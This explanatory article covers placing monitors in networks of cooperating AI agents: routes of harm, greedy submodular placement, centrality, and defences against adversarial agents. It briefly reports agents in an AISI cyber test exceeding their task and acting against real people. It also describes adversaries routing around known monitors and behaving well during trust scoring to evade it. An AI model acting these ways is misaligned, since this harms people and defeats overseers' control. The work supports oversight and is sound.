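# Where to place monitors in a network of cooperating AI agents

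## What is being placed, and what makes a place good?

A multi-agent system is a group of AI programs, called agents, that split a task among themselves. Each agent usually runs on a language model. It receives messages, does its part of the task, and then sends messages to other agents or takes an action such as running code. The overseer, the person or organisation that runs the system, chooses which agents and which connections between them to watch for signs of harm. This choice is called monitor placement. Much of the theory comes from similar choices that engineers have faced for decades, such as where to put pollution sensors in water pipes and intrusion detectors in office networks.

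The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, defines the *monitorability* of an AI system as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Effective monitoring can catch mistakes and unauthorised actions or strategies, then trigger automatic safeguards or bring in a human reviewer. AISI also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly. In a network, an overseer learns little about one agent from a monitor that reads only another, however monitorable each agent may be.

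### The network as a graph

*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) and *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) model a network of cooperating agents as a directed graph, in which the nodes are agents and the edges are one-way message channels between them. The operator declares this graph in the system's configuration, so the overseer has it before the first task runs. But the graph shows only where messages can travel. Li and colleagues point out that routing at run time decides which messages actually travel towards the final output.

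For example, a network of six agents might handle requests for changes to a company's software. Intake reads the customer's request. Retrieval fetches relevant documents and web pages. Planner decides what to change, Coder writes the change, Reviewer checks it, and Release deploys it. There are seven channels: Intake to Planner, Retrieval to Planner, Retrieval to Coder, Planner to Coder, Planner to Release, Coder to Reviewer, and Reviewer to Release. (Planner writes to Release directly to tell it when and where to deploy the change.) Outside content enters at Intake and Retrieval. Harm takes effect at Release, the only agent whose actions reach customers.

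A route is a path through the network from a point where harm can enter to a point where it takes effect. For outside content there are five:

1. Intake → Planner → Release
2. Intake → Planner → Coder → Reviewer → Release
3. Retrieval → Planner → Release
4. Retrieval → Planner → Coder → Reviewer → Release
5. Retrieval → Coder → Reviewer → Release

Unlike the example, real networks often contain loops. A reviewing agent may send faulty code back to the coding agent several times, and a list of routes would then have no end. *BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a method for scheduling audits of agents, removes the loops by giving every message in every round its own node. A later message cannot affect an earlier one, so the enlarged graph has no loops.

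### What a monitor can read

A monitor reads what passes through one place in the network and can raise an alarm or block it. It may be a fixed rule, a trained classifier, another language model or a human reviewer. The placement is the set of agents or channels that have monitors.

A monitor on a channel can read only messages. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent as an underlying model together with a role, a memory and a set of tools. A monitor on an agent can read its inputs and outputs, the tools it calls and, if the model writes out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning too. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarises a May 2026 report drawing on 25 expert interviews, sorts the evidence available to overseers into four surfaces: a model's internal activations, its chain of thought (the written reasoning), its external actions, and the communication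 between agents, which is the only one of the four that travels over channels.

Suppose Coder skips a security test, mentions this in its reasoning, and tells Reviewer that the change is ready. A monitor on the channel from Coder to Reviewer would read only an ordinary message. A monitor on Coder could catch the omission in the reasoning or in the list of tool calls, where the test is missing. OpenAI's study *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the chain of thought outperformed monitors that read only actions. It also found that extra computing time improved a weak monitor's results faster when the monitor could read the reasoning.

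Authenticating a message does not replace reading it. Authentication can establish who sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way, but Li and colleagues note that it cannot show whether the content is true or whether somebody has compromised the sender.

Both kinds of reading depend on the agents using plain text, which they may not always do. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that if agents communicate in latents, the numerical states inside a model, their reasoning and messages could quickly become much harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that monitoring relies on in AISI's pre-deployment tests of frontier models. They found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

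### Why the overseer does not watch everything

With only seven channels, it is tempting to put a monitor on each. The costs turn up quickly.

Wang and colleagues measured how much computation auditing uses. They turned 150 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, into tasks for several agents, some of which were instructed to inject errors. When the audited share of the candidate points rose from 20% to 100%, the auditors' use of tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) rose from about 740 to about 5,570. Earlier audits left less work to redo, so the tokens used for rework fell from 2,840 to 940, but the total still rose from 6,900 to 11,310. Accuracy rose from 76% to 89%, and most of that gain was achieved by the time the auditors covered 40% of the points.

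False alarms also rose with the audited share. On clean runs of the same questions, Wang and colleagues saw none at 20%, 4.67% at 40%, and 12% at 100%. On a second set of tasks, where agents develop research ideas together, the rate under full auditing was 16%. More monitors create more chances for a false alarm, which explains much of the pattern. If each monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, independently of the others, then two monitors raise at least one false alarm in about 4% of harmless tasks, and seven monitors do so in about 13%.

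GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement at AI companies, where monitors flag suspicious transcripts and human reviewers judge whether the activity is concerning. With a thousand harmless tasks a day and ten minutes to review each alarm, false alarms from seven such monitors would take up 22 hours of reviewers' time daily, compared with fewer than seven hours for two monitors. This is one reason to filter alarms before they reach people. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automatic layers, from probes of a model's activations up to automated investigation, as well as a human response.

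The remaining drawback is delay. A monitor that can block a message has to read it before the message moves on. The longest routes in the example contain four channels, so a task could wait four times.

The budget is the limit the overseer sets on monitoring. It may limit places watched, tokens read, delay, false alarms or reviewer hours. Li and colleagues express it as a fraction of the channels and round up, so a budget of 20% allows two monitors in a network of seven channels. The choice of unit matters because an agent and a channel each count as one place, but a monitor that reads all of Coder's reasoning and tool calls reads far more tokens than one that reads only Coder's messages to Reviewer.

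### Where the harm comes from

Some harm begins as an honest error and may not look suspicious at all. Retrieval misreads a document, Planner builds on the misreading, and the mistake grows as it passes from agent to agent. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research non-profit, lists such cascades among six key failure modes of multi-agent systems, along with misinterpretation and loss of information between agents.

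Outside text, such as a web page or a customer's message, can also lead an agent to act against its instructions, and agents that were working properly may then pass the harm along. Zhou and colleagues distinguish the agents an attacker controls from "infected" agents, which were working properly until the attacker's agents corrupted them. Dealing with only the attacker's agents does not clear the network. In their tests, when the defence left the infected agents alone, the attack success rate after three rounds was higher by 11% for attacks on memory and by 30% for attacks through tools than when it dealt with both groups.

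An agent may also pursue a wrong aim with no attacker involved, for example by carrying an ordinary task past its limits. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how, during one of the institute's own cyber tests, agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people.

The cause of corrupted information matters when choosing where to place monitors, because it determines where the harm starts and whether the source can react. There is still a fair case for grouping all of these causes together, as Wang and colleagues do. They call any agent that produces corrupted information "malicious", whatever the cause, because the damage spreads through the same dependencies. But monitors on Intake to Planner, Retrieval to Planner and Retrieval to Coder check all outside content at its first step and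 do not catch an error that Coder makes by itself. An adversary who knows where the monitors are may also steer around them, whereas an agent making an honest mistake does not react to them.

### Four goals, four placements

Coverage is the share of routes that pass through at least one monitored place. Experiments often use the share of successful attacks that do so instead, because routes differ in how often they lead to harm. Both versions measure whether harm passes a monitor, not whether the monitor recognises it.

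If the overseer wants to detect harm at any point along a route, the aim is full coverage, which is easy to achieve in the example. All five routes end in either Planner to Release or Reviewer to Release, so two monitors there cover them all. Errors and wrong aims that begin in Planner, Coder or Reviewer also pass through these monitors, and only a fault in Release itself does not.

The drawback of monitoring these two channels is that only Release comes after them, and it carries out the installation. If a monitor only raises an alarm, the responder must act before the installation finishes. A monitor that blocks can hold the message back, but it makes every task wait, and whatever it misses goes straight into service. Each route crosses only one of the two monitors, so if each monitor catches 80% of harmful messages, one in five gets through. Wang and colleagues add that an auditor who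 waits until the end must read a long record in which the cause is hard to see, and that more of the work must then be redone.

Detecting harm early enough to stop it is therefore a different goal. An alarm is early enough if the monitor and the responder can both finish their work before the harm takes effect. Suppose that every agent spends one minute on a message, that reading a message and answering the alarm together take ninety seconds, and that messages are not blocked in the meantime. An alarm on either channel into Release comes too late, because Release acts after one minute. An alarm one step earlier leaves two minutes, which is enough. To catch all five routes in time, the overseer now needs three monitors: on Intake to Planner, on Retrieval to Planner, and on either Retrieval to Coder or Coder to Reviewer. Even these fail if Planner itself makes the error and writes directly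 to Release. Only a monitor that reads Planner's reasoning as it forms might catch this in time. After its own incident, AISI introduced real-time monitoring of its evaluations before it resumed most of them.

An overseer who cannot cover every route can aim to prevent the most damage. The damage a placement prevents is the sum, over all routes, of how often harm travels along the route, times the loss when it arrives, times the chance that the placement stops it. Counting routes is a poor guide to this total. If each of the two short routes through Planner to Release carries an expected loss of 4 units a month, and each of the three routes through Coder carries 1, then a monitor on Reviewer to Release covers three routes but only 3 units of loss, while a monitor on Planner to Release covers two routes and 8 units. Experiments suggest that in real networks, too, a few channels carry much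 of the damage. A sound estimate of damage needs both what Li and colleagues call a channel's criticality, which is the consequence if harmful content crosses it, and its exposure, which is whether a particular attacker can get content onto it at all.

Finding the source of an error is the goal that differs most from coverage. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent searches the web and another analyses the findings. A wrong fact from the search and a mistake in the analysis may produce the same final answer, so a monitor on the answer alone cannot distinguish them, while a monitor on the search agent's output can. Likewise, the error behind an alarm on Reviewer to Release could have come from any of the five agents other than Release. To determine whether Coder is at fault, the overseer has to compare its inputs with its output, which requires monitors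 on Retrieval to Coder, Planner to Coder and Coder to Reviewer. If both inputs are sound and the output is not, the fault is Coder's. The same three monitors would miss a bad instruction that Planner sent straight to Release.

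## How can a fixed number of monitors cover the most routes?

The overseer has k monitors and a list of places that could hold one. The value of a placement S, written F(S), could be the number of routes it covers or the damage it prevents. The overseer wants to choose at most k places so that F(S) is as large as possible. Engineers call this the sensor placement problem. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026), a survey, covers versions of it in wireless sensor networks, networked control systems and teams of agents that watch an area.

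With two monitors and seven channels there are only 21 pairs, so the overseer could check them all. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical as the network grows. Alexanderian (2025), in *A brief note on submodular optimization*, points out that there are about 10¹⁸ ways, or a billion billion, to choose 20 places out of 80.

### Why the highest scores are not enough

One shortcut is to score each channel by itself and take the k highest scores. In the six-agent network from the previous section, the scores look like this:

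| Channel | Routes it lies on | Routes gained as the first monitor | Routes gained once Reviewer → Release has a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake → Planner | 1, 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Retrieval → Planner | 3, 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Retrieval → Coder | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Planner → Coder | 2, 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Planner → Release | 1, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Coder → Reviewer | 2, 4, 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Reviewer → Release | 2, 4, 5 | 3 | – |

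Coder to Reviewer and Reviewer to Release score highest, with three routes each. But both are on the same three routes, so together they cover only three of the five. *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros, 2014) states that the shortcut of choosing the highest-scoring places is correct when each place contributes a fixed amount, whatever other places are chosen. The paper calls a function with this property modular. Coverage is not modular, because monitors can cover the same routes.

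It does have a weaker property that is almost as useful. A function F is submodular if, for every placement A, every larger placement B that contains A, and every place v outside B,

F(A ∪ {v}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {v}) − F(B).

In words, a monitor at v adds at least as much to the smaller placement as to the larger one. Coverage has this property because a new monitor adds only routes that no other monitor covers, and a larger placement leaves fewer of those. Alexanderian proves that a sum of submodular functions with non-negative weights is also submodular, as is an average of submodular functions over random events. F therefore remains submodular if an overseer weights each route by its expected loss or averages over a thousand simulated attacks.

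Finding the exact best placement is hard despite submodularity. Suppose that every harmful route passes through exactly two agents that could hold a monitor. We can draw each of these agents as a point and each route as a line between two points. Then k monitors can cover all the routes only if k points can touch every line. Deciding whether they can is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for thousands of other problems with no known fast method. Finding the best placement is at least as hard as vertex cover, so it is called NP-hard.

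### The greedy algorithm

In practice, people settle for a placement that is provably close to the best. The greedy algorithm builds one as follows:

1. Start with no monitors.
2. For each free place, compute how much F would rise if a monitor went there.
3. Put a monitor where the rise is largest, breaking ties in any way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are k monitors.

In the example, the first monitor goes on Reviewer to Release, which covers three routes. Coder to Reviewer would also cover three. The last column of the table gives the gains for the second round. The gain from Coder to Reviewer has dropped from three to zero, while Planner to Release still adds two routes, so the second monitor goes there. The two monitors together cover all five routes.

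Greedy does not always find the best placement, but George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that there is a limit to how far it can fall short. Their result assumes that F is submodular, that it is monotone (an extra monitor never lowers F), and that it is zero when there are no monitors.

Let S* be the best set of k places, and let S be the set the greedy algorithm has chosen so far. The gap between them is F(S*) − F(S). Adding all k places of S* to S would close the whole gap, because F is monotone and the combined set is therefore worth at least F(S*). By submodularity, the gains from adding each of these places to S separately sum to at least the gain from adding them all together. At least one of the k places would therefore close at least 1/k of the gap by itself. The greedy algorithm picks the place with the largest gain, so its pick also closes at least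 1/k of the gap.

After each pick, at most a share 1 − 1/k of the gap remains. The gap starts at F(S*), so after k picks

F(S*) − F(S) ≤ (1 − 1/k)ᵏ F(S*) ≤ F(S*)/e,

where e is about 2.718. Greedy therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible value, or about 63%. For small budgets the middle term gives a better figure: 75% for two monitors and 67% for five. Summers and colleagues add that no algorithm with a manageable (polynomial) running time can promise more than 63% for all such functions, unless P = NP. They also note that greedy often does much better than its guarantee.

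The greedy method can also do exactly as badly as its guarantee allows, even in the six-agent network. Suppose that monitors block harmful messages, and let a placement's score F be the number of agents that harm never reaches, added up over the five routes. A monitor on Intake to Planner protects two agents on route 1 and four on route 2, so it scores six. Retrieval to Planner, Planner to Coder, and Coder to Reviewer also score six. If greedy picks Planner to Coder first, the best second monitor adds three, for a total of nine. The best pair, Intake to Planner and Retrieval to Planner, scores twelve, so greedy reaches only 75% of the best score. When the first round ends in a tie, it is therefore worth running greedy from each of the tied places.

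### Saving work with lazy evaluation

In each round, the greedy algorithm computes the gain from adding a monitor at every place that doesn't have one. The overseer can compute these gains by simple counting if it has a table of recorded attacks and the channels they crossed. If it has to run the agents again to test each placement, computing each gain requires a batch of runs.

Lazy evaluation avoids many of these computations. A place's gain never increases as monitors are added, so its gain from an earlier round is an upper limit on its current gain. The overseer sorts the places by their last known gains and recomputes the gain of the top one. If the new gain is at least as large as the last known gains of all the others, that place is the right pick, and the overseer can skip recomputing the rest. Otherwise, the overseer moves it down the list according to its new gain and checks the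 place that is now at the top.

Michel Minoux described this shortcut in 1978. Leskovec, Krause and colleagues used it in their CELF (cost-effective lazy forward selection) algorithm, which they reported ran 700 times faster than plain greedy in *Cost-effective Outbreak Detection in Networks* (2007). The speedup depends on the problem. In the six-agent network, an overseer working down the table by score may recompute four gains before reaching Planner to Release, the fifth of the six remaining channels, and so save only one computation. Zhao, Lui and colleagues warn in *Social Sensor Placement in Large Scale Networks* (2013) that CELF is as slow as plain greedy in the worst case.

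For networks with millions of nodes, Zhao and colleagues search only a random sample of places. About 460 random places have a 99% chance of including one of the best 1%, however large the network is. If every pick from the sample gains at least a fraction λ of what the best available pick would gain, the guarantee becomes 1 − 1/e^λ, which is 55% at λ = 0.8. Most agent networks are small enough that the overseer can check every place.

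### When monitors differ in cost

If the budget counts tokens or reviewer hours, some monitors use more of it than others, and the plain greedy rule can fail badly. Suppose the budget is 10 units. A monitor that reads all of Coder's reasoning uses 10 units and prevents a loss of 11. Ten monitors on separate channels use 1 unit each and prevent a loss of 10 each. The plain greedy rule picks the monitor on Coder, because 11 is the largest single gain, and leaves no budget for the other ten, which together would have prevented a loss of 100.

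Ranking places by gain per unit of cost instead can also fail. Suppose the overseer has a budget of 10. One monitor costs 1 and prevents a loss of 2, while the monitor on Coder costs 10 and prevents a loss of 10. The overseer buys the first because it has the better ratio, and then can't afford the one on Coder. *Multi-type Sensor Placement for PDE-based Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) notes that either rule alone can perform arbitrarily badly, but that running both restores a guarantee. Leskovec and colleagues proved that the better of the two results is worth at least (1 − 1/e)/2, or about 32%, of the best possible result.

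More computation restores the full 63%. *How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (Itkin, 2026) applies a known method to a network of cheap language-model agents, where the budget pays for a few expensive "correctors" that pull their neighbours towards the right answer. The method tries every starting set of up to three correctors, extends each by repeatedly adding the corrector with the highest gain per unit of cost, and keeps the best result. With 80 candidate places, there are about 85,000 starting sets, so the method is practical only if F is quick to compute.

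Itkin also considers whether to buy a few strong correctors or many medium ones. In a network where every agent talks to every other, spreading the budget evenly is best if each extra unit of spending adds less strength than the last. If strength rises steeply enough with spending, a single corrector should get the whole budget. Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters showed diminishing returns for checking facts and mathematics, but increasing returns for tracing what code does. The right mix of monitors may therefore differ between Retrieval and Coder.

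Costs may also rise faster than the number of monitors, for instance when reviewers become overloaded. *Submodular Maximization under Supermodular Constraint* (2026) studies such costs and ranks options by added value divided by added cost. In its sensor-placement tests, this rule's results matched the best solution.

### Water pipes and blogs

Leskovec and colleagues tested greedy placement on two kinds of network. In water supply networks, the task was to place sensors to detect contamination. They simulated how a contaminant would spread from many possible entry points in models of real distribution networks, one with 12,527 nodes. For blogs in 2006, the task was to choose which ones to read to catch the big stories. From the links between posts on 45,000 blogs, they reconstructed 17,589 cascades, each tracing a story through at least ten posts.

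In both networks, the data record when each event reaches each node. An overseer of AI agents could build a similar record by noting when each test attack reaches each agent. Leskovec and colleagues compared three goals: detecting as many events as possible, detecting them early, and limiting how many people or blogs an event reaches before it is detected. For all three, only the most useful sensor counts for each event, which is the first one the event reaches. Alexanderian proves that a function that takes the largest value in a set is submodular, and so is a sum of such functions. Greedy and its guarantee therefore apply to all three goals.

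The goals still lead to different placements. Sensors chosen to detect as many contaminations as possible spread evenly over the water network, while those chosen to limit the number of people affected clustered in densely populated areas. The goals also favor different placements in the six-agent network. Monitors on the two channels into Release cover all five routes, but if they block harm, they protect only Release, once on each route, for a total of five. With monitors on Intake to Planner and Retrieval to Planner, the total is twelve, but they cover only four routes and miss anything that travels directly from Retrieval to Coder.

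An overseer can also combine both aims in one function. In tests on Twitter and the Chinese network Sina Weibo, Zhao and colleagues divided each cascade's size by one plus the delay before the first sensor detected it. A cascade of 1,000 users scores 1,000 if a sensor detects it at once, 500 after one unit of time, and 100 after nine. The choice of time unit matters a great deal because it sets how quickly a late alarm loses value. This function is also submodular.

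Leskovec and colleagues also found a way to judge a particular placement more precisely than the 63% guarantee does. For any placement S, they compute the gain from adding each place outside it, then add the k largest gains to F(S). By the same reasoning as in the proof above, the best placement cannot be worth more than this sum. On their data, this bound showed that the greedy placement was much closer to the best than the 63% guarantee ensures.

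### When returns diminish only approximately

Some monitors are more useful together than separately. For example, the three monitors that can trace an error to Coder can't do so individually. Greedy selection scores each monitor only by the immediate gain from adding it, so all three score zero.

Correlated errors can produce a milder form of the same effect. In Alexanderian's example of three sensors, the second and third share part of their measurement noise. Adding the second sensor to the first yields 0.66 units of information, but adding it to the first and third yields 0.78, because the second and third readings together help separate the shared noise from the signal.

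The submodularity ratio, γ, measures how close a function comes to having diminishing returns. It is the largest number for which the gains from adding places separately always sum to at least γ times the gain from adding them all together. It equals 1 for a submodular function and 0 for the three monitors around Coder. Feldman and Ward (2026) explain in *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint* that, for a function with ratio γ, the greedy algorithm guarantees 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more. This guarantee is 39% at γ = 0.5 and zero at γ = 0.

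Feldman and Ward's own result concerns limits by group, such as a rule that each team of agents may have only one monitor. For a truly submodular function, greedy achieves at least half of the best value under such a rule. But for any γ below 1, they construct cases in which greedy's share of the best value shrinks towards zero as the number of places grows. In these cases, one of two options in a group has the larger immediate gain, and the other makes all later choices more valuable. Greedy takes the first option, and the rule then excludes the second. An overseer might face this choice between a quick filter on Planner and a detailed log of Planner's work that would make every other monitor more accurate.

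Other recent work on sensors and agents establishes diminishing returns only under certain conditions. *FAST* (2026), which chooses sensors to detect a sudden change as quickly as possible, derives a guarantee for greedy but notes that one of its scoring functions may not meet the conditions. Itkin's guarantee for correctors that sit on agents covers an average measure of error, but not the worst case or changes to the links between agents.

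A valid guarantee applies only to the quantity that F measures. In an earlier paper, *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026), that quantity is coherence, a stand-in for how far the agents' beliefs stray from the truth. Itkin shows two placements in a six-node network where the one with better coherence has the larger average squared error. The paper also tests greedy placement on 15 agents in three tightly knit groups. With eight correctors, greedy placement cut coherence (lower is better) from 9.1 to 2.3, compared with 2.5 for random placement and 2.9 for choosing the best-connected agents. Careful placement adds little when more than half of the agents have a corrector.

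*A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection* (Bhargav, Ghasemi and Sundaram, 2026) addresses a harder problem, in which an intruder chooses a path through a building. The defender first places sensors that can each face in one of four directions, then regularly redraws the directions at random. The method values a placement by computing its best random schedule against an intruder who responds with the best mix of paths. The greedy algorithm then adds the sensor that raises this value most. The value is only approximately submodular, because an intruder with two open paths loses little when a sensor closes one of them.

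Bhargav and colleagues simulated a nine-room building with 14 candidate locations and 50 possible paths. In problems small enough to check every placement, the greedy algorithm achieved 92% of the best value on average and found the best placement more than half the time. The value is the negative logarithm of the chance of missing the intruder, so if the best placement misses 10% of intruders, one with 92% of its value misses about 12%. The paper also proves a minimum value for the greedy placement, but this guarantee subtracts a penalty because the problem is not exactly submodular. At the paper's upper limit on that penalty, the guaranteed value is negative for any budget of two or more sensors. The support for the greedy algorithm here therefore comes from the simulations, in which the measured penalty was much smaller.

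### What the guarantee takes for granted

The 63% guarantee applies to F as the overseer defined it. If F subtracts a penalty for false alarms, adding a monitor can lower F, so F is no longer monotone and the proof above fails at its first step. The overseer can avoid this by counting false alarms against the budget instead of subtracting them from F.

F also depends on estimates of how often harm takes each route and how much damage it does. Suppose each estimate may be anywhere from half to twice the true figure. The chosen placement may then be worth half of what the overseer believes, and the best one may be worth double, so the guarantee falls by a factor of four, from 63% to 16%.

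The network should also stay as it was when the overseer collected the data. Zhao and colleagues observe that users constantly join and leave social networks, so sensors chosen on old data become poor at catching new events and have to be chosen again. Leskovec and colleagues ran into a related problem when they limited the total number of posts read. The algorithm then selected small blogs that happened to be in a few large cascades, and these did poorly on later stories. The results improved when they allowed only blogs with at least one post a day. An overseer who places monitors based on a few dozen recorded attacks could make the same mistake with rarely used channels.

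Finally, the guarantee assumes that the routes harm takes do not change in response to the monitors. A placement that covers 90% of past attacks may stop none by an adversary who knows where the monitors are and routes around them.

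## Are the best-connected agents the right ones to watch?

The greedy algorithm needs a list of routes or a record of attacks. A new system has no record of attacks, and the list of routes can become very long. If a task passes through 30 stages and either of two agents can handle each stage, there are more than a billion routes through 60 agents. The overseer could instead watch the agents and channels with the highest centrality scores, which are calculated from the graph alone. Centrality measures how well connected an agent or channel is, or how often it lies between others.

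### Three measures of centrality

An agent's degree is the number of channels it has. In a directed network, in-degree is the number of channels that bring messages in, and out-degree is the number that carry messages out. Degree measures only direct contact, so it does not capture any influence the agent has beyond its immediate neighbours.

Betweenness counts how often an agent stands on the shortest path between two others. For an agent v,

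B(v) = Σ σ(s, t | v) / σ(s, t).

The sum runs over every ordered pair of other agents s and t with a path from s to t. σ(s, t) is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σ(s, t | v) is the number that pass through v. For a channel, the formula counts the shortest paths that use it, including those that start or end at the agents it joins. Using betweenness means assuming that messages take shortest paths and that every pair of agents matters equally.

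Eigenvector centrality gives an agent a high score if it is connected to other agents with high scores:

xᵢ = (1/λ) Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ.

Here aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i sends messages to agent j and 0 otherwise, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of all the aᵢⱼ. This measure suits influence that agents pass on repeatedly, along any path. In a network without loops, such as the six-agent example, it gives every agent a score of zero. Release scores zero because it sends to no other agent, Reviewer scores zero because it sends only to Release, and the same reasoning applies to each agent further back. The same happens in graphs after BRA-Audit has removed their loops.

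Katz centrality avoids this by giving every agent a starting score of 1 and adding a fraction α of its neighbours' scores: xᵢ = 1 + α Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ. With α = ½, the six agents score as follows. The last column gives the scores with the channels reversed, so that an agent gains from the agents that write to it.

| Agent | Channels in / out | Betweenness | Katz, sending | Katz, receiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
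| Intake | 0 / 1 | 0 | 2.19 | 1.00 |
| Retrieval | 0 / 2 | 0 | 3.06 | 1.00 |
| Planner | 2 / 2 | 4 | 2.38 | 2.00 |
| Coder | 2 / 1 | 3 | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| Reviewer | 1 / 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| Release | 2 / 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.13 |

Which of the six agents is best connected depends on the measure. Planner has the highest degree and betweenness. Retrieval ranks first on how far an agent's messages can spread, and Release ranks first on how much reaches an agent.

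### How a hub spreads a wrong answer

The case for watching hubs is clearest in a star network, where one central agent exchanges messages with all the others, called leaves, and the leaves can't message each other. Many systems with a coordinating agent have roughly this shape. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali et al., 2026) studies what happens when one agent in such a network insists on a wrong answer. It uses the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to describe how people change their opinions in a group.

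Each agent holds a belief, here a set of probabilities over the possible answers to a question. After each round of messages, agent i's belief becomes

bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t).

The first term pulls the agent back to sᵢ, the belief it held before any discussion. Its strength, γᵢ, is the agent's stubbornness. The second term keeps part of the agent's current belief, and αᵢ (unrelated to the α in Katz centrality) sets how much. The third term adds the influence of the agent's neighbours, where wᵢⱼ is the weight agent i gives to agent j, and each agent's weights sum to 1.

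Suppose γ is 0.2 and α is 0.5, so the three terms have weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. A leaf starts 90% sure of the right answer, while the hub, its only neighbour, gives that answer a 0% chance. After one round the leaf's confidence is 0.2 × 90% + 0.4 × 90% + 0.4 × 0%, or 54%. After two rounds it is about 40%, and it settles at 30%.

Abedini and colleagues derive formulas for the adversary's share of the group's final average belief. With six agents, the values above, and equal weight for every neighbour, the share is 72% for an adversary at the hub, 40% in a network where every agent writes to every other, and 29% for an adversary at a leaf. They prove that this order holds in any such network of three or more agents. Adding honest agents to make a group of 20 only reduces the share to 68% for an adversary at the hub, but reduces it to 9% for one at a leaf.

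They then tested these predictions on language models. Agents built on six different models discussed 200 multiple-choice questions, half on common sense and half on choosing the right software tool, for ten rounds. One agent, the adversary, had instructions to defend a wrong answer. The success rate here is the share of honest agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, counting only questions that all the honest agents got right without an adversary. In six-agent networks, it averaged 0.65 with the adversary at the hub of a star, 0.33 in the fully connected network, and 0.24 with the adversary at a leaf.

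The equation described the agents' stated beliefs well, even though the agents wrote ordinary messages and never calculated it. It explained 85% to 98% of the variation in those beliefs, depending on the model and the task. When the researchers fitted it to the first seven rounds of discussion and used it to predict the last three, it explained 77% to 97%.

These results show where a corrupted agent does the most harm, which may not be where a monitor catches the most. In a star, both places are the hub, because a wrong claim from one leaf must pass through it to reach another. The experiment can't show which measure of centrality an overseer should use, because the hub of a star scores highest on all of them. In the fully connected network, every agent has the same score on every measure, so centrality gives no guidance, although the adversary still succeeded a third of the time.

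An overseer could also limit an adversary's influence instead of reading its messages. Abedini and colleagues tested this by scoring each agent on ten questions with known answers and telling the other agents how far to trust it. Averaged over the three kinds of network, this cut the adversary's success rate for GPT-5 mini from 0.19 to 0.02. But when the adversary behaved well during the scoring and the scores then stayed fixed, the rate rose to 0.83. Continuing to check a random fifth of the questions brought it down to 0.35. Another reason to monitor the hub is that, in the model, trust scores have no effect on a corrupted hub, because the leaves have no other neighbour to give more weight.

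### Cutting off the hub

The network's shape also affects how well isolating a suspected agent works. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph neural network, a model that learns from nodes and their connections, to estimate from all the agents' messages after each round how likely each agent is to be under attack. It then cuts the outgoing channels of the agents it flags. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, this lowered the attack success rate by 12.5 to 33 percentage points in chains of agents and by 10 to 39 points in stars, depending on the language model.

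*G-Safeguard* learns from examples of agents under attack, which an overseer may not have. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector only on normal conversations, adding random noise to some agents' messages to imitate an attack. The detector turns each agent's reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, combines this with the averages for the agent's neighbours and for the whole network, and flags the agents that differ most from the rest. On a kind of attack that neither system had trained on, BlindGuard rated a compromised agent as more suspicious than a sound one 73% to 79% of the time, compared with 60% to 64% for G-Safeguard.

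Miao and colleagues describe a case in a star network where a compromised leaf was pushing a wrong answer to a question about where a fox hunter might live. The detector mistakenly flagged the hub, but cutting the hub's outgoing channels still stopped the spread because the wrong answer could not get past the hub. In a network with irregular connections, the same kind of mistake can leave other paths open.

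This is one case, and cutting off the hub also stops the leaves from helping each other. On questions without an attack, the defended and undefended stars were both 90% accurate, but each agent could answer these multiple-choice questions alone. In the six-agent network, an overseer who cut Planner's outgoing channels would leave Release without instructions on when and where to deploy the change.

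Star networks are not always the most vulnerable, either. Miao and colleagues compared them with chains, trees and random networks on six sets of attacks, each with three compromised agents. Without a defence, the star had the highest attack success rate on three of the six sets. The largest difference was for attacks through agents' instructions on common-sense questions, where the rate after three rounds was 50% in the star and 33% in the tree.

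How much a faulty hub matters also depends on the task. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) built star networks of seven agents, six of them faulty. On questions about which requests are safe to answer, the agents' final accuracy was 34% when the hub was faulty and 94% when it was sound. The gap was much smaller on mathematics problems, at 74% and 87%. Each task had only ten questions. Because only one agent was sound, these results reflect the position of that agent as much as the effect of a faulty hub. In a later test, agents adopted the answers of more confident neighbours. A sound agent at the hub corrected all six leaves, while a sound agent at a leaf corrected only the hub.

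### Well-connected people as early sensors

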